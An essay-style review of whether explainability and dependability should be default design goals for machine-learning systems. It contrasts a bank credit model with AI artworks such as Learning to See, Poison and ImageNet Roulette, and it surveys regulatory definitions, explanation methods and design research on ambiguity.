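# Explainability and Dependability as Default Design Goals for Machine-Learning Systems: The Case For and Against

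## What explainability and dependability mean and how they became default requirements

Designers, regulators and researchers commonly expect explainability and dependability from machine-learning systems, software that derives its behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain why the system produced a given output. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Bank supervisors, aircraft makers and legislators have written one or both into their requirements. Critics in art, interaction design, philosophy, medicine, law and computer science object that people now ask for the two properties out of habit, even where they do little good or get in the way.

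A bank's credit-scoring model and an art installation are at opposite ends of the dispute. The model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely that person is to repay, and the bank refuses the loan if the estimate is below a certain level. The installation, Memo Akten's *Learning to See* (2017), points a camera at a table of everyday objects that visitors move around by hand. Neural networks (models built from many layers of simple numerical units) redraw the live picture as scenery, so a phone charger can turn into surf. According to Akten's description, the networks draw on five collections of images, including ocean waves, fire and Hubble telescope photographs, and the display switches from one to another every 30 seconds.

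Most people would say the bank should be able to explain a refusal, and would at least want its model's errors to be rare. The same expectations seem misplaced for the installation, where no visitor loses anything when a charger comes out as a wave, because Akten built the software to do that. Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast in *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity*, a study of nine AI artworks. They grant that dependability is important for safety-critical systems and credit checking, and point out that artists have long treated glitches as raw material. They also report a widespread assumption that AI in general should be dependable, which one can doubt while fully agreeing about the bank.

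### Why and how

"Explainability" has no agreed definition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, collects several. US banking agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks whether the people affected can understand how the system arrived at an outcome. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, defines it as how far a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A page of equations might meet the US definition but would plainly fail to meet the British one.

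Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability to mean why a model produced an output, such as a recommendation to refuse an application. They use interpretability to mean how the model works, and specifically the extent to which a person can understand its inner workings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse, a conflict that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention in a footnote. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how the system made a decision, interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user, and transparency concerns what happened. NIST has also changed its definition of transparency. Its 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk tied transparency to whether an output gives enough information to judge compliance, while the 2023 document defines it as the extent to which information about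 a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it.

A lender that promises an "interpretable" model is promising a readable mechanism in the BIS sense, but a meaningful account of the outcome in the NIST sense. The BIS usage is more useful for comparing arguments, because many of them depend on whether a person can know why a model produced an output without knowing how the model works. In that usage, anyone who can follow a model's inner workings can also explain its outputs, but not necessarily the reverse. Interpretability and explainability are both matters of degree, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

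### One refusal, five accounts

Suppose a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and missed one payment in the past year. The explanation the bank can give her depends on its model.

In a decision tree or a generalised additive model, the calculation is also the explanation. A decision tree applies a series of if-then rules. An applicant might be refused because her income is below £45,000 and she missed a payment in the past year, and a clerk can read those reasons from the path through the tree. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input, like a points table. Suppose every applicant starts at 50 points and needs 60 for approval. If her income adds 10, her debt subtracts 8 and the missed payment subtracts 7, she ends with 45 and is refused.

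Models become harder to understand as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a claim from cognitive load theory that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes, so people can inspect a tree with thousands of branches but can't understand it. Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that an engineer could print out every weight and activation in a neural network, but that for all but the most trivial problems, nobody would understand the printout.

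Large neural networks have no readable path from input to output, so engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the network has produced it. Suppose the bank's network gives the applicant a 62% chance of repaying, while the average applicant gets 80% and the cut-off is 75%.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates how much each input contributes to the 18-point gap between her estimate and the average. It starts from the average, adds her facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the estimate. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Income might account for 11 of the missing points, the missed payment for 5 and the debt for 2.

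LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the network only around a single case. It generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the network on each, and fits a simple equation to the outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The equation might show that, for people very like her, an extra £1,000 of income raises the estimate by a little under one point.

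A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, rather than apportioning the decision among its inputs. For example, it might tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this form may serve laypeople better than a technical account.

These three accounts each explain a single prediction, which *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls a local explanation. A global explanation covers the model as a whole. The applicant wants to know about her own case, while the bank's model validators and its regulator care more about the general pattern.

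A post-hoc account can also be wrong. A separate method cannot guarantee faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. LIME's equation is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network, and Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, point out that simpler surrogates generally do worse at predicting the model's output. Even a surrogate that predicted every output correctly might not be faithful, since Sheh and Monteath note that only one of the infinitely many explanations that can fit a decision matches the process behind it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes to the input can lead to drastically different explanations, and that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.

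A faithful description is also not a justification. An applicant can learn from SHAP that her income lowered her score by 11 points, but not why it is right to weigh income so heavily. McDermid and colleagues argue that reasons of that kind trace back to the people who made the decisions during the model's development.

### Dependability and its attributes

Dependability comes from an older branch of engineering concerned with computers that must keep working when parts of them fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", with the emphasis on justification. The second provides a criterion by which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

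Dependability has always allowed for some errors, so someone has to decide what rate and severity of failure is tolerable. This takes some care for a credit model because its output is a probability. If the model gives a group of borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, a single default doesn't show that the service is failing, but a 30% default rate does.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. A bug in a data feed (fault) might drop a zero from the applicant's income, so that the bank's computer records it as £3,000 (error) and the bank refuses a loan it should have granted (failure). If nobody applies that day, the fault stays dormant.

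Dependability covers five attributes. The definitions in the table come from Avižienis and colleagues; the applications to the two systems are illustrations.

| Attribute | Definition | Credit model | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | returns a score when a branch asks for one | runs during opening hours |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | keeps giving sound scores month after month | keeps responding to visitors' hands |
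| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings | causes no ruinous run of bad loans | has no cable that could injure a visitor |
| Integrity | absence of improper alterations | nobody tampers with the model or the records | nobody swaps in other images |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | staff can correct and retrain it | staff can replace the camera |

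The installation needs a good deal of dependability, but it doesn't need to recognise a phone charger as a phone charger, and no attribute on the list requires that. Accuracy matters only through the phrase "correct service", which depends on the function that someone has specified. By that standard, a frozen screen is a failure, but showing surf in place of a charger is not. Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020), in *Learning to See*, name "continuous, meaningful human control" as a design aim of the work, and a display that ignored the visitor's hands would defeat that aim. Avižienis and colleagues also allow that a given system may not need every attribute.

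Consistency and robustness are also common concerns in machine learning, and both figure in attempts to measure the reliability of AI agents. Consistency means giving the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Large language models often lack it because they draw each next word at random from the likely candidates. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or surroundings change. For example, a credit model that always gives the same application the same score is perfectly consistent, but it has poor robustness if those scores stop being useful when a recession changes who repays.

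Neither property depends on how the output strikes its audience. Sivertsen and colleagues draw a useful distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity. Uncertainty is a property of the computation, and includes noise in the data, such as blurry images or wrong labels, and the doubt in every statistical inference. Ambiguity arises between a person and an artefact when the person can interpret the artefact in more than one way. The 62% in the loan case is uncertain, but it isn't open to several interpretations. A picture that could show either cloth or sea is ambiguous, even if the computation behind it is certain.

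### One goal without the other

A system can meet either goal without meeting the other. For example, a bank might still decide loans with a points table from twenty years ago. The table is interpretable and explainable, since any clerk can explain any refusal point by point. But it isn't dependable, and its refusals are bad, because the people who repaid loans then are a poor guide to who repays now.

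Suppose a bank has used a neural network to score loan applicants for years. Staff have compared its estimates with what borrowers later did, in strong and weak economies, and its failures have stayed within the bank's limits. This is verification, which means checking outputs or performance against an outside standard without explaining how the outputs arose. It gives the bank grounds for trusting the network even though nobody can say why it refused a particular person.

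The two goals are connected through the loan officer who acts on the score. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and one hope is that explanations will help the officer notice the error. Whether they do has to be tested in experiments, since it doesn't follow from the definitions.

### What makes a goal a default

A default design goal is a property that people presume every system needs, so anyone who leaves it out must justify doing so. It is weaker than a universal requirement, which allows no exceptions, and stronger than case-by-case judgement, which leaves the person who wants the property to argue for it. If explainability is a default, Akten must justify leaving his networks unexplained, which he could easily do, whereas without that default a regulator who wants explanations must justify asking for them.

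Official texts tend to presume that systems should be explainable and then qualify that presumption. NIST calls accurate but "opaque and uninterpretable" systems undesirable, but concedes in the same document that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting". Sheh and Monteath report a growing view that in many applications people will trust AI only if it explains its decisions as well as performing well. They then show how much the need varies. When a service robot has surprised its user, a plausible story may be better than the true one, while safety and compliance investigators need the true reason. One of the stricter rules that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which forbids a firm to consider an outside supplier's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

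One example of a harmless unexplained system does very little to refute a default requirement, because a default allows exceptions. To shift the burden of proof, a critic has to show that exceptions are common enough or that meeting the requirement has serious enough drawbacks.

People also want explainability for different reasons. Some value an explanation for itself. An applicant refused by a bank may think it owes her reasons even if they change nothing, and this idea lies behind legal rights to an explanation. More often, people value explanations as a means to goals such as trust, fairness or finding mistakes. Renftle and colleagues criticize a fixed pattern in the research literature, in which authors name a property that a model lacks, present an algorithm that is supposed to supply it, and assume, often without argument, that the property will bring about some goal. They observe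 that people can come to trust a technical system through its reputation and past performance, without anybody making it interpretable.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that call explainable AI indispensable for satisfying some aim of users, developers, deployers, regulators or affected people. Most only asserted this link, and a minority offered empirical evidence for it. Agreement on the goal therefore came well before the evidence for it, though this does not show that explanations fail to serve those aims.

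When explanation is a means to an end, other means may serve that end equally well. If years of verification give the loan officer equally good grounds for trusting the score, explanation is no longer needed for that purpose, though the applicant still has a claim to reasons. Dependability is easier to justify as a means, because a model that keeps misjudging applicants harms them directly, but any one attribute of dependability still matters only as far as its absence would harm somebody.

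### How the two goals became requirements

Work on dependability began earlier than work on explainability. Avižienis and colleagues trace their vocabulary to 1980, when two professional bodies set up a joint committee on the basic concepts of fault-tolerant computing. A book in five languages followed in 1992. Manufacturers whose products carry passengers later brought these concerns to machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) was written by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, among others. The group belongs to a research programme called Dependable and Explainable Learning. It counts explainability and robustness among seven main challenges for certification, the process of establishing that a system is fit for service. Unlike conventional software, whose instructions determine what it does,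 a learned component gets its behaviour essentially from data, and the group explains that this affects engineers' ability to certify it.

Explainable AI goes back to the expert systems of early AI research. Bank supervisors were making a similar demand by 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" which bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in a credit rating. The large modern effort came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which conceived its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the aim was for users to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. In a progress briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions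 a user might want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Only the first of these strictly requires an explanation; a good test record could do much to answer the others. DARPA also expected explainability to involve some loss of performance, and planned a range of techniques to cover what it called the "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

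NIST's 2023 framework then included both goals among its characteristics of trustworthy AI, listing reliability, safety, security and resilience alongside explainability and interpretability. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, and its use is voluntary. NIST is now revising it. The notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but does not mention explainability.

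The European Union's AI Act makes both goals legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, but in qualified terms. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*, consolidated text). *Recital 72* attributes this requirement to the opacity and complexity of certain systems. The instructions for use must cover a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which falls well short of requiring an explanation for every output. For dependability, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state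 of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

Both articles will apply to the credit model, because the Act's Annex III lists the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but neither applies to an artwork like *Learning to See*. According to an annotated edition of *Article 13*, the transparency duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

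In interface design, the expectation has no such legal text behind it, but it applies more widely. Sivertsen and colleagues describe dependability and explainability as widely accepted aims in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and they contrast the open-endedness of art with the usability principles of traditional design. Designers who work with machine learning also have a practical reason to want both. Sivertsen and colleagues cite research in which professional designers struggled to know what a learned system could do and how well, and to plan for the range of outputs it might generate. Predictable behaviour and clear explanations would make that work easier, whether the product is a banking app or a toy. Yet the field has had a dissenting tradition since 2003, when William Gaver and colleagues proposed that designers treat ambiguity as a resource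 rather than only as a problem to solve.

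## The case from art and interaction design for unexplained and error-prone systems

### Ambiguity as a design resource

Software designers usually try to make clear what a product is for and what it is doing. Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003) argued in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* that doubt can be useful, and took many of their examples from art. They distinguished three types of ambiguity by where the doubt comes from.

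Ambiguity of information arises when an artefact presents information that is blurred, incomplete or implausibly exact. In *The Butcher's Son* (2017), a portrait that Mario Klingemann generated with neural networks, a seated naked figure has an obscured face, and parts of its torso and limbs are missing or transparent. Ambiguity of context arises when a thing is put where its usual meaning no longer holds. Gaver and colleagues cite Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as sculpture. Ambiguity of relationship arises when people are unsure of their own part in what is happening. *Biometric Mirror* (2018), an installation from a Microsoft research centre, photographs a visitor's face and rates it for attractiveness, weirdness and emotional stability, and the visitor has to decide how seriously to take the ratings.

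*Experience as Interpretation* (Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, 2004) argues that users construct an experience by interpreting it, rather than passively receiving one that designers control. *Staying open to interpretation* (Phoebe Sengers and William Gaver, 2006) develops this idea, suggesting that several interpretations of one system, even competing ones, can usefully coexist, particularly in homes and public places. A designer who accepts this can build a system that raises questions and leave users to answer them.

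Machine learning adds uncertainty that comes from the computation rather than from anyone's interpretation of it. *Prototyping with Uncertainties* (Giaccardi, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance, as in a coin toss, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more data might reduce. A model also has to generalise to new cases, and its predictions become less certain as those cases get further from its training data.

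An output can be ambiguous even when it looks certain. *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), an app by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, labelled the faces in uploaded photographs. It labelled Hillary Clinton "flutist, flautist, flute player" in a picture of the White House Situation Room. The label is unqualified, yet a viewer could take it as a joke, a malfunction or a comment on whoever wrote the list of labels.

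### How Sivertsen and colleagues chose and read nine artworks

Sivertsen and colleagues studied art made with computer vision and image synthesis, using the 2003 framework in which Gaver and colleagues listed ten tactics for creating ambiguity, such as over-interpreting data to encourage speculation. They wanted works that together covered as many of these tactics as possible, and they considered only works whose artists had published a technical account of how they used machine learning. Three of the five authors, all with experience of making and researching AI art, listed candidates and assigned tactics to each one independently. The whole group then discussed the disagreements until they reached consensus.

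They read the chosen works as a critic would, alongside the artists' documentation, and asked at which stage of the machine-learning process each ambiguity arose. Two of the researchers had visited one work, *Poison*, in person. They studied the others through websites, images and video. Christian Sivertsen, the lead author, helped make *Poison*, so he knew it well but also had a stake in it.

They found seven techniques.

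| Stage | Technique | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Data | reuse data or models with questionable categories built in | *ImageNet Roulette*, *Biometric Mirror*, *in transitu* |
| Data | assemble a new dataset that makes a claim of its own | *Machine Bias*, *POSTcard Landscapes from Lanzarote* |
| Training | use upscaling to produce strange visual details | *The Butcher's Son* |
| Training | keep an under-trained model | *Poison* |
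| Training | turn still pictures into moving, responsive ones | *Poison*, *Unsupervised* |
| Application | apply a model outside its domain | *Learning to See* |
| Application | point a model at particular people | *in transitu*, *Machine Bias*, *ImageNet Roulette*, *Biometric Mirror* |

At the data stage, the artists work with the categories a model can learn. In *Machine Bias* (2018), Nushin Yazdani questioned predictive policing by generating faces from photographs of US prison inmates and presenting these faces as those of future prisoners. The duo Varvara & Mar trained one model on tourists' photographs of Lanzarote and another on pictures representing the local view.

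At the training stage, artists interfere with the model's fit to its data or with the form of its output. Upscaling normally turns a small generated image, perhaps 64 pixels square, into a crisp one of 1,024 pixels square. Klingemann used it to build whole bodies out of generated scraps of skin and hair, and kept the resulting oddities. For *Unsupervised* (2022), Refik Anadol trained a model on 138,151 images from the archive of New York's Museum of Modern Art and had it generate gradually changing shapes and colours without reproducing any particular work.

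### Poison, in transitu and Learning to See

The MUNCH museum in Norway exhibited *Poison* in 2021. Visitors stood in a room where projections on three walls showed the interior from Edvard Munch's "Green Room" paintings, and the perspective changed as they moved. The makers built three-dimensional renderings of the painted room and then used style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one image in the manner of another. Engineers normally train a network until it has captured the regularities in its data. The makers of *Poison* deliberately chose an earlier, under-fitted version, so the projections stayed blurry and kept shifting. They wanted the blur to match the ambiguity of the paintings, which art historians still debate.

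For *in transitu* (2022), the artist Ada Ada Ada, a trans woman, periodically uploads photographs of herself naked from the waist up, along with the gender that five image-analysis systems assign to each. For one photograph, Face++ returned male and face-api.js returned 57% male, while Microsoft's Azure returned female, Amazon's AWS 99% female and Clarifai 97% feminine. The pictures differ only slightly in hairstyle and expression, but the results vary widely. Some systems have classified the same picture in opposite ways, each with nearly 100% confidence. All five appear to treat gender as one of two categories or as a point on a scale between them. On those terms, they can't all be right, and viewers can see this by comparing the results, a rough kind of verification that doesn't require an explanation of how any of the classifiers works.

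In *Learning to See*, Memo Akten applied his networks to things they had never been trained on, whereas engineers usually choose training images that resemble what a model will meet in use. A network trained only on waves can produce only waves, so it keeps roughly the composition of whatever the camera shows and fills it with surf. Documentation of the installation shows the camera's picture next to the network's, which makes the mismatch between training and use obvious. A credit model has the same mismatch when a recession changes who repays, but its scores look no different from before, and a loan officer can't compare them with the outcome because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

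### Ambiguity of process

Sivertsen and colleagues conclude that the three established types of ambiguity only partly explain these works. They propose a fourth, ambiguity of process, in which how a thing was made is open to more than one interpretation. Yazdani's generated portraits look merely distorted until a viewer learns that they derive from photographs of prisoners, and then has to wonder what such a dataset could show about future crime. Sivertsen and colleagues argue that the process is ambiguous to the artists too, who often cannot predict what a given model will do with a given dataset. They treat the new type as overlapping with the other three, since an ambiguous process often also produces ambiguous information. Dyer and Petersen (2021), in *De-signing Ambiguity*, had already criticised the 2003 framework for locating ambiguity in the relation between finished artefacts and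 their users. In their view, it arises earlier and more intensely, in the first stages of design.

Designers often receive a finished model and have little access to the training process, so they can do little beyond arranging the model's inputs and outputs. The artists, by contrast, made design decisions about which data to include, when to stop training and where to use the result. A bank makes the same decisions when it builds a credit model, and they affect applicants whether or not anyone at the bank thinks of them as design.

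Other design researchers have treated uncertainty as a material. In *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021) complained that designers saw it as an obstacle and had not found a use for it. They derived three concepts from four case studies. "Thingly uncertainty" means that an artefact driven by machine learning has a variable relation to its surroundings. "Futures creep" means that such technologies bring uncertainty into people's relation to time, as a navigation app might when its changing predictions determine when someone leaves home. "Pattern leakage" means that a model's patterns can shape the world they are supposed to represent. For instance, if a model marks a district as risky, lenders may withdraw from it, and residents may then become more likely to default. This example offers designers little opportunity, and it suggests that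 uncertainty can be harmful even when it is treated as a material.

In 2016, Lucian Leahu questioned whether some of a model's apparent failures are really failures. As Sivertsen and colleagues describe his proposal, an engineer who expects the world to divide into discrete objects will count it as an error when a network fails to reproduce one of them cleanly. Suppose a network has learned what a dumbbell is from photographs in which someone is always holding it, and now draws every dumbbell with an arm attached. The drawings are wrong as pictures of dumbbells, but they accurately reflect how dumbbells and arms appear together in the photographs. Leahu calls such results "ontological surprises" because they reveal relations that nobody expected, though this one is informative only to someone who already knows what a dumbbell looks like.

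### The argument for designing with errors

Sivertsen and colleagues use the artworks to challenge both default goals. Their argument about dependability runs as follows.

1. Some uncertainty remains in every learned system, however carefully engineers train it.
2. Many commercial products hide this uncertainty from their users.
3. Users and designers who cannot see it are less able to judge how good a system is.
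4. In some settings, particularly at home and in play, visible errors can be harmless or even enjoyable.
5. Designers should therefore sometimes build experiences around errors instead of hiding them.

Few engineers would dispute that some uncertainty is unavoidable, but they could still disagree about how much a system should have. The makers of *Poison* chose a model with more uncertainty than necessary. Sivertsen and colleagues cite research, much of it on games, in which seeing a system's errors helped people understand what it could do. They also cite recordings of family dinners where people found humour in the mistakes of voice assistants such as Alexa, and games in which players try to catch a model's errors.

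Most of this evidence supports openness about errors, which is compatible with dependability and may even improve it, but none of it is a reason to want more errors. A family that knows when its voice assistant mishears can rely on it for what it does well. A system is dependable, by definition, if people can justify trusting it, and they can justify that trust better if they have seen the system fail.

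The aesthetic version of the argument does conflict with the usual goal of reducing errors. Musicians have made a recognised genre out of digital glitches, and Sivertsen and colleagues report that Aaron Hertzmann, who writes on computer-generated art, has suggested that artists may have to start breaking image generators as the generators improve, or the results will look like ordinary photographs. For these artists, a model that makes fewer errors is a worse tool. Some critics similarly worry that training language models for dependable output narrows the range of what the models write.

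Errors can hurt people even in an artwork. *ImageNet Roulette* drew its labels from ImageNet, a widely used collection of about 14 million labelled images, whose categories for people included racial and gendered slurs. Julia Carrie Wong, a *Guardian* journalist, reported that the app labelled her with a racist slur. Crawford and Paglen meant to expose the labels, and people uploaded their photographs voluntarily, but a company whose photo-sorting product returned the same result would have no such defence. Sivertsen and colleagues exempt safety-critical systems and credit checks, so their claim is about where the goal should apply and does not change the bank's obligations.

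### The argument for leaving a system unexplained

The argument against explainability is bolder, because it predicts how people will behave.

1. Ambiguous things prompt people to interpret them.
2. A person who is interpreting an AI system may start to question its reliability and its biases.
3. People tend to over-rely on AI, which is especially dangerous when the stakes are high.
4. Explanations might make this worse by strengthening people's belief in the system's ability to decide.
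5. An unexplained system, or one whose mystery designers deliberately heighten, might therefore encourage more critical thought than an explained one.

Sivertsen and colleagues pose the last two steps as questions, without claiming to answer them. They also consider an absurdly overconfident AI, which fits the tactic of giving implausibly exact information. They make an exception for credit checks and safety-critical systems when they discuss dependability, but not when they discuss explainability. Over-reliance is most worrying in those same high-stakes settings, so if the conjecture is right, it applies to a bank's credit checks too.

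Their method could not show whether the prediction about critical thought is right. They interviewed no visitors and did not measure what anyone thought before or after seeing a work. They interpreted nine works themselves, nearly all by established artists or from recognised venues. They relied on the artists' accounts of how the works were made, which they acknowledge they could not check. They point out that their analysis mostly depends on the main idea behind each use of the technology and seldom on technical detail. That is a fair defence of the seven techniques, but it does not support the prediction. Testing the prediction would require experiments in which people receive a system's advice with and without explanations, and researchers on over-reliance have run many of these.

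The artworks also support the prediction less than they first seem to. The nine works cover every tactic in the 2003 framework except "Point out things without explaining why". Sivertsen and colleagues attribute this gap to artists who document their technique also tending to explain their artistic choices. The study therefore recommends unexplained AI without including a work that fits this tactic. The works that most plainly invite criticism of AI also depend on what the artist tells the audience. Crawford and Paglen, for example, published an essay about the dataset behind *ImageNet Roulette*, so people who tried it could find out where its labels came from. They did not explain why the network matched a particular face to a particular label, but the origin of the categories is arguably what a critic of the system most needs to know.

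People can also interpret a system without criticising it. Someone who sees a puzzling output can conclude that the machine is unreliable, or that it has information they lack.

Sivertsen and colleagues end by speculating that an AI should embrace ambiguity if it is to count as intelligent, because human thinking is uncertain and often inexplicable even to the thinker. They conclude that AI might be "interpretable rather than explainable", by which they mean open to interpretation. Engineers use "interpretable" in almost the opposite sense, to mean that a person can follow how a model works. The comparison with people has limited force, since a loan officer has to give the applicant a reason even when the officer's own thinking is obscure.

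### Inexplicability in prayer

Research on prayer has since produced some evidence from potential users. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) first asked eight young Korean Christians to keep prayer diaries for two weeks. The diarists valued self-reflection, serenity, community and, above all, authenticity, which meant a genuine connection with the divine. Several found serenity by taking chance events, such as a friend's remark or a verse in a sermon, as answers to prayer.

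The researchers then designed four AI services on paper and showed them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. Daily Thankful would search a person's messages and photographs for things to be grateful for. Question for Your Prayer would ask probing questions about a prayer. Prayer of the Other would display strangers' prayers on related themes. Prayer of the Past would print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at a seemingly random moment, though the software would have picked the entry to suit the user's recent concerns.

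Participants expected to find comfort in the old entries and in other people's prayers, even though they could not tell what would appear. Kwon and colleagues infer that AI's obscurity can be useful here because it lets people find their own meaning. They compare this with earlier research by Woodruff and others on Jewish households that automate their lights for the Sabbath, when religious rules restrict the use of technology. When the automation failed, many residents took the failure as divine will and made it part of their observance.

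The same participants also worried about unpredictability. One said a resurfaced prayer could bring back a traumatic experience, and another wanted moderators to screen strangers' prayers. A third feared that even small changes in AI-generated content could steer a person's prayer in a misleading or "cult-like" direction. Kwon and colleagues list opacity among the reasons AI seemed out of place in such an intimate relationship, and they argue that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice.

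Participants did not use a working system, and no one compared an explained version of a service with an unexplained one. Participants said they liked mostly the content, such as a reminder of hardship overcome, and the link to inexplicability is the researchers' interpretation. Daily Thankful, in which the AI does the most to direct the prayer, had the most participants willing to use it (14 of 21, compared with 12 for Prayer of the Other). Kwon and colleagues present their proposals as broad ideas from one group of mostly young believers and say they did not aim for general conclusions.

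Even so, the study makes it harder to argue that unexplained systems make users more critical. A user of Prayer of the Past who takes a printed page as an answer from God has interpreted the output freely but has not questioned the software. She might be just as comforted if she knew that it had matched the page to last week's journal entry, or she might feel deceived. The claim that ambiguity helps users find personal meaning and the claim that it gives them critical distance need separate evidence, and the prayer study offers some evidence only for the first.

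### Explanation for people who make things

Some artists and researchers have responded to the same dissatisfaction by redefining explainability rather than abandoning it. In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to "technocentric" explanations, which describe a model's mechanism or serve productivity. They drafted the manifesto from the themes of a 2024 workshop with 39 participants, then revised it after conference visitors stuck comments on a poster of the text. They adopt a broad definition of explainability that includes information about a model's data and performance, and add the model's effects on society and the environment.

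Bryan-Kinns and colleagues value glitches as much as Sivertsen and colleagues do, but for the opposite reason. They want artists to use glitches to reveal the inner workings and limits of AI, so that an error serves as an explanation. *in transitu* could support either position. Its viewers aren't told how a classifier reached its answer, but they learn that these systems force gender into two categories or onto a scale between them. This counts as an explanation under the broad definition, but not under the narrower one, which requires an account of why a system produced a particular output. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two groups comes from this choice of definition.

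*Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns, 2026) proposes "material explainability", a range of activities and artefacts that turn AI models into materials that artists and designers can work with. Material explainability aims at the kind of knowledge a potter gains without chemistry, by handling clay and learning how far it will stretch before it tears.

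Their case study concerns autoencoders, neural networks that compress a sound into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. The possible lists form a latent space, and a musician can make new sounds by moving through it and having the network turn each point into sound. This is difficult to control because a latent space may have 64 dimensions, few of which correspond to anything a musician would recognise, such as pitch or loudness. The researchers built a toolkit, Latent Terrain, that maps a path through this space onto a flat surface, so that a musician can play it with a stylus on a tablet. They also published tutorials, working examples and ready-made models.

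The toolkit itself had to be accurate. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Terrain* that a simple network for turning stylus positions into latent values smoothed out rapid changes, so the music lacked dynamics. They fixed this by first converting each position into a set of waves of different frequencies, which lets the network learn finer detail. In a test with drum sounds and one of the autoencoders, a standard measure of the distance between the rebuilt audio and the original fell from 28.2 to 2.4, close to the autoencoder's own score of 2.3. A setting in the toolkit also affects the balance between under-fitting and over-fitting, so a musician can adjust a property that the makers of *Poison* got by choosing an early version of their model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other musicians have made remarkable instruments with the smoother behaviour, and offer theirs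 as an alternative.

Four artists made works with the toolkit. Jiatong Liu described learning to deal with unpredictability by trial and error "without fully eliminating uncertainty", and Dan Hearn called his way of working "explorative and serendipitous". Nico García-Peguinho found the models less intuitive than conventional synthesisers and said musicians often have to build their own tools for these models, "which makes them harder to work with". All four artists co-authored the paper on the toolkit, so their reflections are not an independent evaluation, though their involvement makes their complaints more credible.

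These accounts distinguish between audiences and artists, two groups that the argument for unexplained AI tends to merge. An audience may enjoy not knowing how a work was made, while the artist benefits from understanding the model and from controls that respond predictably. The makers of *Poison* could choose an under-fitted model only because they knew what under-fitting does. Material explainability does not help a refused loan applicant, who cannot experiment with the model and wants to know why the bank said no. It might help the bank's staff if they could change an application and see how the score changed.

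### From galleries to ordinary products

Designers often accept uncertainty while they work and remove it before they finish. Giaccardi and colleagues describe a standard model of design in which designers first open up a problem and then converge on a reasonably stable solution. They find little agreement about how much uncertainty to keep, except perhaps that it depends on context. The artists kept uncertainty in the finished work, but the maker of an ordinary product may not be able to, because the product may lack the features of a gallery that make this possible.

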